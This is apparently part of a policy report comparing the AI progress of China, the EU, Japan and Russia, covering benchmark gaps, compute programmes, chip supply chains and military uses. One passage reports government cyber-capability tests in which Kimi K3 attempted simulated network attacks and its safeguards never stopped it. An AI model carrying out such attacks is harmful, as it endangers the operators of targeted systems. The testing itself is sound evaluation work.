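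In 2024 a group that included scientists from the PLA's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a system they had built on an early version of Meta's open-weight model Llama to answer questions about military intelligence. Some PLA tenders from 2025 name DeepSeek's models. The paper and the tenders show what researchers have tried and what units wanted to buy, but not what soldiers use.

The Chinese political scientist Qi Haotian writes that China and the U.S. have both already put AI widely into weapons and support systems, and that both are exploring how it could help commanders to combine intelligence and to direct fire. His essay, in the Tsinghua University collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), is too general to help much in judging how far either military has got.

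Open weights make Chinese military use especially hard to follow. For the US government to use o3 at Los Alamos, OpenAI had to deliver the weights under guard. A PLA unit can download Kimi or DeepSeek and run it on a closed network without a contract or the company's knowledge, though it still needs the hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that one recommended setup for Kimi K3, Moonshot's model of July 2026, uses at least 64 AI chips. A unit with those chips could be using a new model within days of its release without anyone outside knowing.

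### Could China have a secret AGI project?

The Chinese programmes described so far are public, and their leaders promote them. Chan describes a Chinese effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but it aims to make the country self-sufficient in chips. The effort became more urgent after the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. The latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome these restrictions.

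China's chip shortage makes a large secret project less likely. Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing chips, so they use older ones in a process that costs more and produces a larger share of defective chips. The companies that train China's public models already have too few chips. To train a secret frontier model, the state would have to deprive those companies of chips they need or have a large supply that foreign analysts had missed.

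A smaller project would be easier to hide. Training R1 took only about a fifth of the computation that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, a model almost two years older. A state laboratory could train a model of R1's size on a fraction of Wuhan's capacity. If specialised for code-breaking or missile guidance, such a model might be very useful, but it would not put China ahead in general AI.

Foreigners might well fail to notice a secret Chinese project. Hannas and colleagues complain that the United States and its allies have no reliable system for tracking China's AI progress even when the work is public. Recorded Future says that China's AI regulations mainly delay developers who want to offer a model to the public, so a laboratory that keeps its model to itself would escape much of the regulatory scrutiny. The public evidence cannot rule out a secret project, but it gives good reason to doubt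 that one is training general models on the American scale.

### How far behind are China's models?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed". It relies on Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. The votes give each model a score like a chess rating. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503 and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464, a difference of 2.7%.

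That percentage doesn't mean much, because only the difference between two scores matters in a chess-style rating. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 39 points means that users would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. People who chat with the two models therefore find them almost equally good, but their votes don't measure how the models do on work that most users never give them.

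CAISI (2026), the US government's testing office, got a very different result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it called the most capable Chinese model it had tested. It used nine sets of problems in hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, all chosen before it saw any results. To combine the scores, CAISI assumed that each model has an ability and each problem has a difficulty, and that the chance of success depends on the difference between them. By this measure V4 was about as good as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

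DeepSeek's technical paper puts V4 three to six months behind the frontier, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. But CAISI points out that on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looks about as good as American models that were only two months old.

Others have measured the distance differently. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on 70 short hacking tasks. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi made a personal judgement after allowing for tests that overstate a model's ability. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, used the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, based on the first day that a released closed model reached an open-weight model's current score.

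| Source | Date of comparison | What it compares | Distance behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Stanford HAI | March 2026 | Best Chinese and American models, by users' votes | 39 points, or 2.7% |
| CFR, quoting DeepSeek | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and American models | About 8 months |
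| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models, on short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| thezvi | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and closed models | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Tom's Hardware, reporting Mozilla | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, by length of task | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 93 days |

### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of difficult science questions, V4 answered 90% correctly in CAISI's evaluation and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 96%. On PortBench, a test CAISI has never published in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Companies can tune their models for published tests, sometimes unintentionally, when the questions end up in the training data. The public tests therefore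 probably overstate V4's ability, though PortBench may also just be harder or require a skill that V4 lacks.

Results vary even within hacking. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks. Kimi K3, a stronger model, was much further behind American models at turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the leading models gained full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi in none. In a simulated company network, Kimi completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards never stopped it from trying. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users could not have got the same results from those models.

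Many of the estimates are only indirectly about China. Mozilla and Raschka, for example, compare open-weight models with closed ones. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the best Chinese model is sometimes closed. In March 2026 Dola-Seed, a closed Chinese model, scored higher on Arena than GLM-5, the best open-weight model there. Leaving out closed Chinese models can therefore make China look further behind than it is.

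The lag also depends on the date chosen. Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on 1 September 2026. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro 52 days after that, on 23 October, and released the weights 64 days after it, on 4 November. Raschka's 93 days run to 3 December. A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until the next release, even though Kimi has not got any worse. Rankings also change quickly. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in October on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. By 4 December it was 11 or 12 points behind the best closed models on that index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

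All these comparisons use released models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Given how long GPT-4 and Mythos took to reach the public, China is probably some months further behind the best American models, including unreleased ones, than the published figures indicate. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but a company that is behind and wants users has less reason to wait.

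Distillation makes the gap harder to interpret. A company distils a rival's model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale, and OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns. Thezvi thinks Moonshot distilled Claude for Kimi K3, but that this explains only part of the model's quality. Chan agrees that there is a limit to how much distillation can improve a model, and points to the Chinese companies' published original research, which Americans have recognised. A company that relied on distillation could follow the leader closely without ever overtaking it, and would fall behind if American companies stopped selling access to their best models.

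Compute probably explains more. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, more than 35 times Alibaba's yearly average. Chinese companies have partly made up for this gap by designing models that use only part of their network for each word and storing the weights less precisely to save memory. Chan also mentions smuggled chips and computers rented abroad.

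It is unclear whether the gap is closing. Western analysts used to put Chinese models at least six months behind, but Chen reports that GLM-5.2 undermined that consensus. AISI found a narrower gap in hacking than the six to ten months it had measured in 2025. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, the open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and trends like these seldom last. CFR suggests that the gap may be widening, because American companies are using AI to build their next models faster. Thezvi says Kimi K3 is fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models were, but each month now contains more progress.

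At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models are probably three to six months behind the best released American ones in most kinds of work. They are further behind on long and difficult tasks such as breaking into a well-built program. No public test supports the claim that China is ahead overall or that the United States leads by several years.

### Why DeepSeek surprised Washington

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's inauguration. R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem step by step before answering, competed with o1, then OpenAI's best. The following week Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, the largest such loss in US history. Newspapers called R1's release a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957.

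Unlike the work on Sputnik, DeepSeek's progress was public. The company had released the weights of V3, the model before R1, in December 2024 and described its methods in published technical papers. Hannas and colleagues write that DeepSeek's earlier work had attracted little attention outside China. The Soviet physicist Flyorov had correctly inferred from missing American papers on uranium that the United States was working on a bomb, but before R1 Americans mostly drew no conclusions from the Chinese papers available to them.

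R1's low cost probably surprised people more than its quality. Washington had restricted chip sales on the assumption that leading AI needs enormous amounts of compute. Epoch AI's figures suggest that xAI's Grok 3, released a month after R1, used almost 90 times as much compute in training and scored about the same on Epoch's index, although R1 had the advantage of reasoning before it answered. DeepSeek was also following other companies, and it is usually cheaper to reach a level that someone else has already shown to be possible. So R1 is better evidence that a country could catch up cheaply than that it could take the lead cheaply.

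Recorded Future prefers a different Cold War comparison, the "missile gap". In the late 1950s American leaders feared that the Soviet Union, which hid its weapons, had far more missiles than they did. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the gap did not exist, and President Johnson later admitted that the country had been "harboring fears we didn't need to harbor". The comparison is a useful warning that fear of Chinese AI can also make the United States spend too much. But it fits R1 badly, because in 2025 Americans had underestimated a rival that published its work.

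People can underestimate China's public AI work and overestimate its secret work at the same time. An analyst who reads Chinese papers and tests Chinese models can judge the public work quite well, but will learn very little this way about unreleased models or the PLA. R1 showed that many people in Washington had not done this reading and testing. R1 is not evidence that China has made an even larger advance in secret, though people who missed the public one could easily assume so.

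### Is China racing for AGI?

Hannas and colleagues see R1 as confirmation that the United States and China are racing to build AGI, and say that the Chinese government shares this goal with the country's companies and institutes. The institutes with AGI in their names, the Wuhan programme and the state funding for AGI research support their view. They also think Americans miss much of the race because they look only for large language models.

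Chan told Congress the opposite. He said that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI but want to use AI as a powerful general technology throughout the economy. He said China is competing instead to make models cheaper and more efficient, to get people to use them, and to put AI into robots, cars and factories. The push to get people to use the models is partly why Chinese companies give their weights away. The Chinese company Unitree said it had made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and AI in physical machines is a key target of a new $138 billion state investment fund.

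Chinese scholars give a similar account. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, in the same collection as Qi, writes that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. He describes the American approach as building ever better models and the Chinese one as building infrastructure, by which he means computing networks, data systems and places to apply AI. The important difference is that he presents both as paths towards AGI. He thinks China is spreading its risk and will get there gradually, if anyone does, while the Americans have staked a great deal on one method. He also suggests that markets alone are poorly suited to developing something so uncertain and expensive, so he expects the state to coordinate the work.

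Translation adds to the confusion. The Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either "general-purpose artificial intelligence" or "artificial general intelligence". Hannas and colleagues translate it both ways, as "General Artificial Intelligence" in the name of the Wuhan platform and as "AGI" in the description of its purpose. Glenn had a similar problem when he read AGI into the "general technology" of China's 2017 plan. Readers can't tell from the phrase alone whether an official means a human-level mind or a chatbot with many uses.

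Some critics think American companies invented much of the race, or at least promoted it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the story back to 2017. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on AI, and in January 2025 he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". His company had won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. The Wire China reports that AI companies have used the same argument to ask for power plants, access to copyrighted material and an end to state regulation. It adds that the Biden administration reportedly imposed controls on chip exports partly to stay ahead of China in AGI.

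The companies clearly had something to gain, but their claim could still be true. Transformer accepts that some people who warn about China sincerely believe what they say. Transformer is not entirely detached either. It discloses that its main funder, Open Philanthropy, also funded CSET, where Hannas and colleagues work and which the article names among the groups that shaped Biden's policy. The companies' lobbying helps explain the tone in Washington, but China's actions are a better test of the claim. DeepSeek aims to build AGI, and Moonshot has released models only months behind the American ones.

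CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* objects to Chan's picture on different grounds. It accepts that the two countries are heading in different directions, but argues that this framing hides more basic questions, such as whether either can spread AI through its economy and pay for it. Chan's own account gives another reason for caution, because he attributes China's priorities partly to Beijing's policy and partly to a shortage of chips and money. If Beijing cannot win a race for compute, it has good reason to say it prefers other goals, and it might change those goals if it had the chips.

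China and the United States can also race without agreeing on what they are racing toward. Qi writes that neither is willing to look weak in military AI and that each treats the other's new systems as a reason to spend more. He fears that they could win the race and still end up insecure. This could happen even if Chinese officials do not believe in AGI, as long as they believe that the Americans are seeking a decisive advantage, which American leaders repeatedly say they are.

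On balance, some Chinese companies and state institutes are racing for AGI, while the central government focuses mainly on applying AI and making chips. The evidence for a national race to AGI is weaker than Hannas and colleagues suggest, because funding a few institutes costs a large state very little. A better test may come as China's chip supply improves. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and Cambricon, a smaller rival, expected to make 500,000. Chan's view will look right if the government lets companies spread such chips across factories, hospitals and offices, and wrong if it gathers them in a few places to train very large models.

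## The European Union and Japan: public programmes that depend on foreign chips and models

The EU and Japan get most of their AI chips from American companies, and neither has a model that matches the best American or Chinese ones. Yet ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of the best machines for printing advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals and tools used with them. China is short of advanced chips partly because it cannot buy those machines. Glenn put both the EU and Japan on his 2023 list of racers, and their governments now spend public money on data centres and models, largely because they fear losing access to foreign ones.

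### The European gigafactories

The EU's largest AI project is a plan for up to seven "AI gigafactories", data centres where companies and researchers could train and run large models. The European Commission opened the bidding on 30 July 2026. It offers up to €10 billion in EU and national money and hopes to attract at least €20 billion from private investors, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. Europe's most powerful existing public AI centre has 25,000 top-end chips. Four of the new sites would eventually need at least 75,000 each, and the other three at least 100,000. Elon Musk's xAI already had 100,000 such chips in one data centre in 2024.

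The EU has committed only €1 billion, for the first phase of its AI gigafactories, and another €4 billion depends on its budget for the years after 2027. Open Future's opinion piece *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the authorities promise to buy computing time once a site is running, but the private partners have to raise the money to build it. The EU's purchases cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and national governments must spend at least as much as the EU.

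Some likely bidders doubt that this will be profitable. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports complaints from anonymous participants that few companies want to rent compute to train their own models, and that the subsidy does not cover buildings, staff or electricity. The repeated delays suggest that these doubts are real, although bidders would want a larger subsidy in any case.

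In October the organisers moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December because they had received none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The EU's supercomputing body then gave bidders for the four smaller sites until 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their budget procedures, as EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) shows. On 25 November it gave bidders for the larger sites until 30 December, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026).

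The lack of bids in October proves little, since companies often submit at the last moment. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said 77 projects had initially come forward when the Commission expected four or five. She called the delay very regrettable and hoped work could start within a year, as ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports. The winners have up to 18 months after signing a contract to begin operating, so if they sign in mid-2027, the first site may not open until the end of 2028. That would be later than the EU envoy's deadline for Europe to catch up, which Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) puts at about mid-2028 at the latest.

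The gigafactories will also run on foreign chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to ensure the winners can get hardware, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. Large American cloud companies may become major customers, and Open Future points out that the services they run there may be exempt from the site's sovereignty conditions.

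### Plans for a European frontier model

In June 2026 the Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model in all 24 official EU languages. The model must have more than 400 billion weights, which the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) describes as typical of the world's most advanced systems. But size is a poor guide to ability. Heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* notes that Domyn had already made a model with 355 billion weights, and it still had to compete for the compute to build a frontier one.

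EuroHPC JU (2026) announced that the prize is up to 2.5% of the EU's public supercomputing capacity for one year. If that capacity were 100,000 top-end chips, which is four times as many as the largest centre has and probably more than the EU has, the consortium would get at most 2,500. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, a reasonable rate for Nvidia's H100, they could perform about 32 trillion trillion operations in a year. That is eight times Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train DeepSeek's R1, but only half its rough estimate for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. EUROPA could make a useful open model with that much computation, but it would need a much more efficient method to match the best models of 2027.

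A newer project may get more compute. On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) presents it as a way to pool public computing capacity and private investment. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and the German company Schwarz Digits, have pledged €800 million over five years, partly in computing time and engineering help, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*. The governments are also considering giving the project 100 million hours of chip time a year, equal to about 11,400 chips running day and night. If these were H100s, each year they could do roughly twice the computation used to train GPT-5, but EFAI's laboratory would have to divide it among many projects.

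The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Its founders want to study new learning methods, AI for scientific research and models that predict how the physical world responds to an action. This seems a sensible choice for Europe, because a laboratory with fewer chips than its rivals is unlikely to build a better large language model using the same methods. It might, however, find a way to build general AI with fewer chips. The founders intend to practise open science, so such a discovery might not stay secret for long, but they have not yet set the rules for publishing models and weights.

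The EU has no official aim of reaching AGI. The EUROPA competition asked for a general-purpose system that adapts to many fields, which comes close to the looser definitions of AGI, but Commission president Ursula von der Leyen talks mostly about getting AI into hospitals, factories and farms. In November 2026 she also warned that if Europe has to rely on foreign AI, "our progress will be at the mercy ..." (Yeni Şafak, *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*). Europeans had seen an example of this risk in June, when American export controls led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 for nineteen days.

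Brussels is considering a €50bn fund to reduce its reliance on American and Chinese technology, according to a Financial Times report cited in Stanciuc's *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum* (2026). An industrial plan that von der Leyen received in November would raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15%, according to IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026).

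### How far behind is Mistral?

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, makes Europe's best-known models. On 6 October 2026 it released a preview of Large 4, which has 1 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them at a time. Mistral called it competitive with the world's strongest open models and well ahead of any other open model from the United States or Europe.

Independent tests were less favourable. Artificial Analysis gave Large 4 a score of 38 on its index, the highest for any model from outside the United States and China. But it trailed open models from four Chinese companies, Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). The best Chinese models are probably three to six months behind the best American ones, so a reasonable guess is that Mistral is six months to a year behind the Americans. The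 testers used a preview that Mistral said it was still improving, so the finished model may do somewhat better.

A model can be behind the frontier and still be useful. Mistral markets Large 4 to businesses that worry about losing access to closed models, according to *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026). Customers who have downloaded the weights can keep using them whatever the US government decides. ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in 2025. The two companies now plan to develop computing capacity in Europe together, according to *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

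### Military AI in Europe

The EU has no army, and its treaties leave national security to the member states. It supports military technology mainly through the European Defence Fund, which has almost €8 billion for 2021 to 2027. The fund pays companies and institutes from several countries to develop equipment together. It also covers ships, satellites and other equipment, so AI gets only part of the money. The fund cannot support weapons that select and attack people without meaningful human control.

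The French armed forces use general models from a domestic supplier, Mistral. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an agreement that opens Mistral's models to all its forces and to several public research bodies, including the one that designs France's nuclear warheads. The models run on French infrastructure under the ministry's AI agency. In 2024 the ministry ordered a classified supercomputer for AI, called Asgard, from Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French company Orange. France therefore has the means to train Mistral's models further on secret data. In March 2026 the Pentagon was still planning such training for American models.

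Helsing, a Munich company founded in 2021, makes AI for weapons. In 2025 its software flew a Swedish Gripen fighter in test flights, with a safety pilot on board, and practised long-range combat against another real aircraft. Software that flies a fighter needs far less compute than a general model. The company also makes attack drones and has supplied Ukraine. In February 2025, Helsing and Mistral agreed to work together on models that combine vision, language and action.

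### What the AI Act leaves out

The EU's main law on AI, the AI Act, does not cover purely military systems. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", and a private contractor gets the same exemption as a ministry. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so a system that Mistral built only for the French army would be exempt, but the Act would apply if the company also sold it to banks or the police.

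The Act's civilian rules, some of which have yet to take effect, require developers of high-risk systems to assess the dangers, register most such systems in an EU database and report serious incidents. A company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must publish a summary of its training data. It must also notify the Commission if training took more than 10 trillion trillion operations, which a thousand H100 chips could perform in nine or ten months. A defence ministry that trained such a model purely for its own use would not have to tell the public or the Commission.

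The exemption hides less from the public than this suggests, because companies' technical reports to the Commission are largely confidential anyway and governments kept military systems secret long before the Act. The exemption's main effect is that European AI regulators have no right to inspect these systems, so outsiders have to rely on national parliaments, courts and leaks for information.

### Could a European state be secretly ahead?

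A secret frontier programme run by the EU itself is very unlikely. The EU invites public bids for its large computing projects, and 18 governments signed the purchasing agreement for the gigafactories. Those governments have found that project hard to organise even in public.

A single country could keep a secret better, and France is the most plausible candidate. It has nuclear weapons laboratories with long experience of secrecy, a classified AI computer and a company, Mistral, that can train large models. But Mistral works on such models full time, with private investment, and is still months behind the frontier. To overtake the Americans, a French ministry would need either a much better method or a large stock of chips that nobody has noticed. A secret version of a Mistral model, trained to analyse submarine sounds or intercepted messages, is much more plausible.

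### Japan's AI law and domestic models

Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The law does much more to support AI than to restrict it. It set up a headquarters led by the prime minister and requires a national plan. It lets the government investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but not fine them. The Act calls AI important to national security and says Japan should keep the ability to develop it at home.

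AGI is not an official aim in Japan either. The country's first national AI plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025, aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. An older government research programme called Moonshot has a goal closer to AGI, which is to create robots by 2050 that learn on their own and act alongside people.

In February 2024, Japan's economy ministry started GENIAC, which helps pay for the compute to train Japanese models. It supported 10 projects in the first round, 20 in the second and 24 in the third. The programme helps many teams gain experience but gives none of them enough chips for a frontier model. Some teams have also built on foreign models. ABEJA, a Tokyo company in the programme, made a Japanese model by training Alibaba's Qwen further.

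In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported a more concentrated plan. The ministry would provide about ¥1 trillion over five years, then worth about $6.4 billion, to help a new company build a model with about 1 trillion weights. The company would have engineers from SoftBank and the Tokyo start-up Preferred Networks. The five-year total was about 1% of what four American technology companies planned to spend in 2026.

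Masayoshi Son, the founder of the telecommunications and investment group SoftBank, is the most openly ambitious leader in Japanese AI. In 2024 he predicted that an AI 10,000 times smarter than people would exist within about ten years. SoftBank trains its own Japanese models and had more than 10,000 Nvidia chips by mid-2025. But it has bet far more on the American company OpenAI, in which it had invested more than $30 billion by the end of 2025 for a stake of about 11%.

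Sakana AI, which former Google researchers co-founded in Tokyo in 2023, looks for ways to do without huge amounts of compute. One of its methods merges existing open models in many combinations, tests the results and combines the best to make new models. Another, the AI Scientist, uses existing language models to propose experiments, run them and write up the results. Both methods start from models that someone else paid to train. Sakana has published both methods, so a rival with more chips can use them too.

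None of this has brought Japan near the frontier. Mistral's Large 4 was the best model from outside the United States and China in October 2026, so any Japanese models that Artificial Analysis had tested must have scored lower. Some may be better than Mistral's at particular tasks in Japanese. The Japanese government itself uses American AI. In October 2025 its Digital Agency announced that civil servants would get OpenAI's models through an internal platform.

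### Japan's supercomputers

ABCI 3.0, a Japanese government research machine that opened fully in January 2025, has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips. At the same rate of 400 trillion operations a second per chip, it could complete GPT-5's training computation in about ten months. A secret project of that size is physically possible in Japan, but the machine's many users would notice if they lost access for most of a year. The resulting model would match one from 2025 at best.

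Japan's next flagship supercomputer, FugakuNEXT, should start operating around 2030. Fujitsu is designing its main processors, and Nvidia is supplying the chips that will handle most of the AI computation. The planners want it to perform at least 600 billion billion low-precision operations a second, which equals the combined peak speed of about 150,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

| Programme | Compute | Timing |
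|---|---|---|
| EUROPA | Up to 2.5% of the EU's public supercomputing capacity for a year | Winner chosen in June 2026 |
| EFAI | About 11,400 chips running all year, still under study | Laboratory to start in the second quarter of 2027 |
| EU gigafactories | At least 75,000 or 100,000 chips per site in the second phase | First sites perhaps by the end of 2028 |
| ABCI 3.0, Japan | 6,128 chips | Running since January 2025 |
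| FugakuNEXT, Japan | Equal to about 150,000 H100 chips at peak | Around 2030 |

The EU's plans are larger, but they need many governments and private investors to agree. Japan can decide faster and has less to spend.

### Japan's armed forces and the constitution

Japan renounces war in Article 9 of its constitution and undertakes never to maintain "war potential". Governments have long interpreted this as allowing the minimum force necessary for self-defence, so Japan can have the Self-Defense Forces. The article mainly limits the purposes for which Japan may use force. It does not mention technology or stop the ministry from using AI or doing secret research.

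Japan's defence ministry published its first basic policy on AI in July 2024. It lists seven priorities: finding targets, analysing intelligence, command, logistics, uncrewed vehicles, cybersecurity and office work. The ministry has reason to automate because the armed forces recruited only about half the people they wanted in the 2023 financial year. In June 2025 its procurement agency issued guidelines that require a legal and technical review of high-risk AI weapons before development. Japan says it will not develop lethal weapons that work entirely without human involvement.

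The ministry's spending shows similar priorities. Its budget for the 2026 financial year included about ¥100 billion for SHIELD, a coastal defence system that relies on large numbers of drones. Japan and the United States also agreed in 2023 to jointly research AI for the uncrewed aircraft that will fly with Japan's next fighter. These projects need AI that can recognise targets and steer aircraft, which doesn't require a frontier model.

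Japan could keep a small AI project secret. It has had a strict law on state secrets since 2014, and in 2025 it introduced security clearances that also cover company staff who handle sensitive economic information. Recruiting would be harder, because the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's academics, has opposed military research since 1950, and many universities still avoid it. The best-paid AI researchers also have offers from American companies. A secret Japanese model for intelligence work is plausible, but a secret frontier model would need more talent and chips than Japan's leading companies have assembled openly.

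### Control over the supply of chips

The best argument that Europe and Japan still matter is that nobody can make the most advanced chips in quantity without them. Nvidia's manufacturer in Taiwan depends on the Dutch company ASML, whose most advanced machines print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Japanese companies make about 90% of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on which the patterns are printed. Tokyo Electron, also Japanese, makes nearly all the machines that apply it in factories that use extreme ultraviolet light.

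The Netherlands and Japan have already used this power against China. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, and in 2023 both countries tightened their controls on older equipment. This has probably slowed Chinese AI more than anything Europe or Japan has done with its own models. But they acted under heavy American pressure, and the United States also has leverage over ASML because the company makes its light sources in San Diego.

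Japan could disrupt chip production faster by withholding photoresist than the Netherlands could by withholding machines. A factory can keep using a machine for years if it can maintain it, but it uses up chemicals every day, and photoresist spoils within months. In 2019, during a political dispute, Japan tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other materials to South Korea. Japan still granted licences, so Korean factories kept running, and Korea began to develop its own suppliers. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

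China is looking for substitutes as well. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The machine had not yet produced working chips, which the government was aiming for in 2028.

A country that controls chipmaking equipment can slow down a rival, but that control does not give it a frontier model. Japan is trying to make advanced chips again through Rapidus, a company heavily subsidised by the government that aims for mass production in 2027. In Europe, BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML have promised new chip design centres, but Hürriyet Daily News reports that the chips designed there will be for cars, aircraft and robots, so they will not replace Nvidia's in the gigafactories.

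In principle, Europe and Japan could also offer Washington reliable supplies of equipment in return for guaranteed access to American models. They are unlikely to threaten to cut off those supplies, because both rely on the United States for defence.

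## Russia: large ambitions, few chips and much battlefield use

In 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI would become "the ruler of the world". Russia appears on Glenn's list of racers largely because of that remark. Since then Russian companies have built some respectable language models, and the army has put AI into its drones. But Russia cannot legally buy the chips that train frontier models, and its own factories don't make comparable ones.

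### Putin's remark and the national AI strategy

Putin was giving a televised lesson to open the school year. Meyer (2017) reported in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* that he also warned of threats that are difficult to predict. Putin said that nobody should have a monopoly on AI and that Russia would share its knowledge with other countries, but he announced no programme.

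Russia adopted a national AI strategy in October 2019 and revised it in February 2024, according to Pogled.info's *Путин се отказа от прогнозата си от 2017 г* (2026). The 2019 text makes AGI, which it calls "universal (strong)" AI, a goal of basic research. It describes a system that could solve varied problems and adapt as a person does. That is more explicit than China's 2017 plan. But the strategy's headline target is for AI to contribute more than 11 trillion roubles to the country's output by 2030, as Infobae's *Putin nombró al jefe del FSB, al ministro de Defensa* (2026) reports.

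On 26 November 2026 Putin took back his prediction at a conference run by Sber, the state-controlled bank that makes the GigaChat models. Having the latest AI no longer guarantees technological superiority, he said, according to *IN BRIEF*, a summary of the speech by the state news agency TASS. He proposed extending the strategy to 2036 and said Russia would keep developing its own large general models, so that no foreigner could press a "button" and stop everything working. TASS does not list AGI among his points. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reports that he also said the most advanced models cost more and more and need giant computing centres.

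Russia's spending is consistent with the speech, although a leader who cannot afford to pursue AGI has a reason to play it down. *Как России построить "суверенный интеллект". И будет ли он суверенным?* (2026), an article on the Russian site Ukraina.ru, puts AI's share of a 2025–2030 national programme at 70 billion roubles. That is around $900 million, or about what the four big American technology companies together planned to spend every half day in 2026.

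The military and security services have a say through the presidential AI commission that Putin created in February 2026. Its members include the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, and the head of the FSB, the domestic security service. Putin had already told Belousov to prepare a report on further measures to develop AI for defence, according to CNews' *Путин поручил создать национальный план развития и внедрения ИИ в России* (2026).

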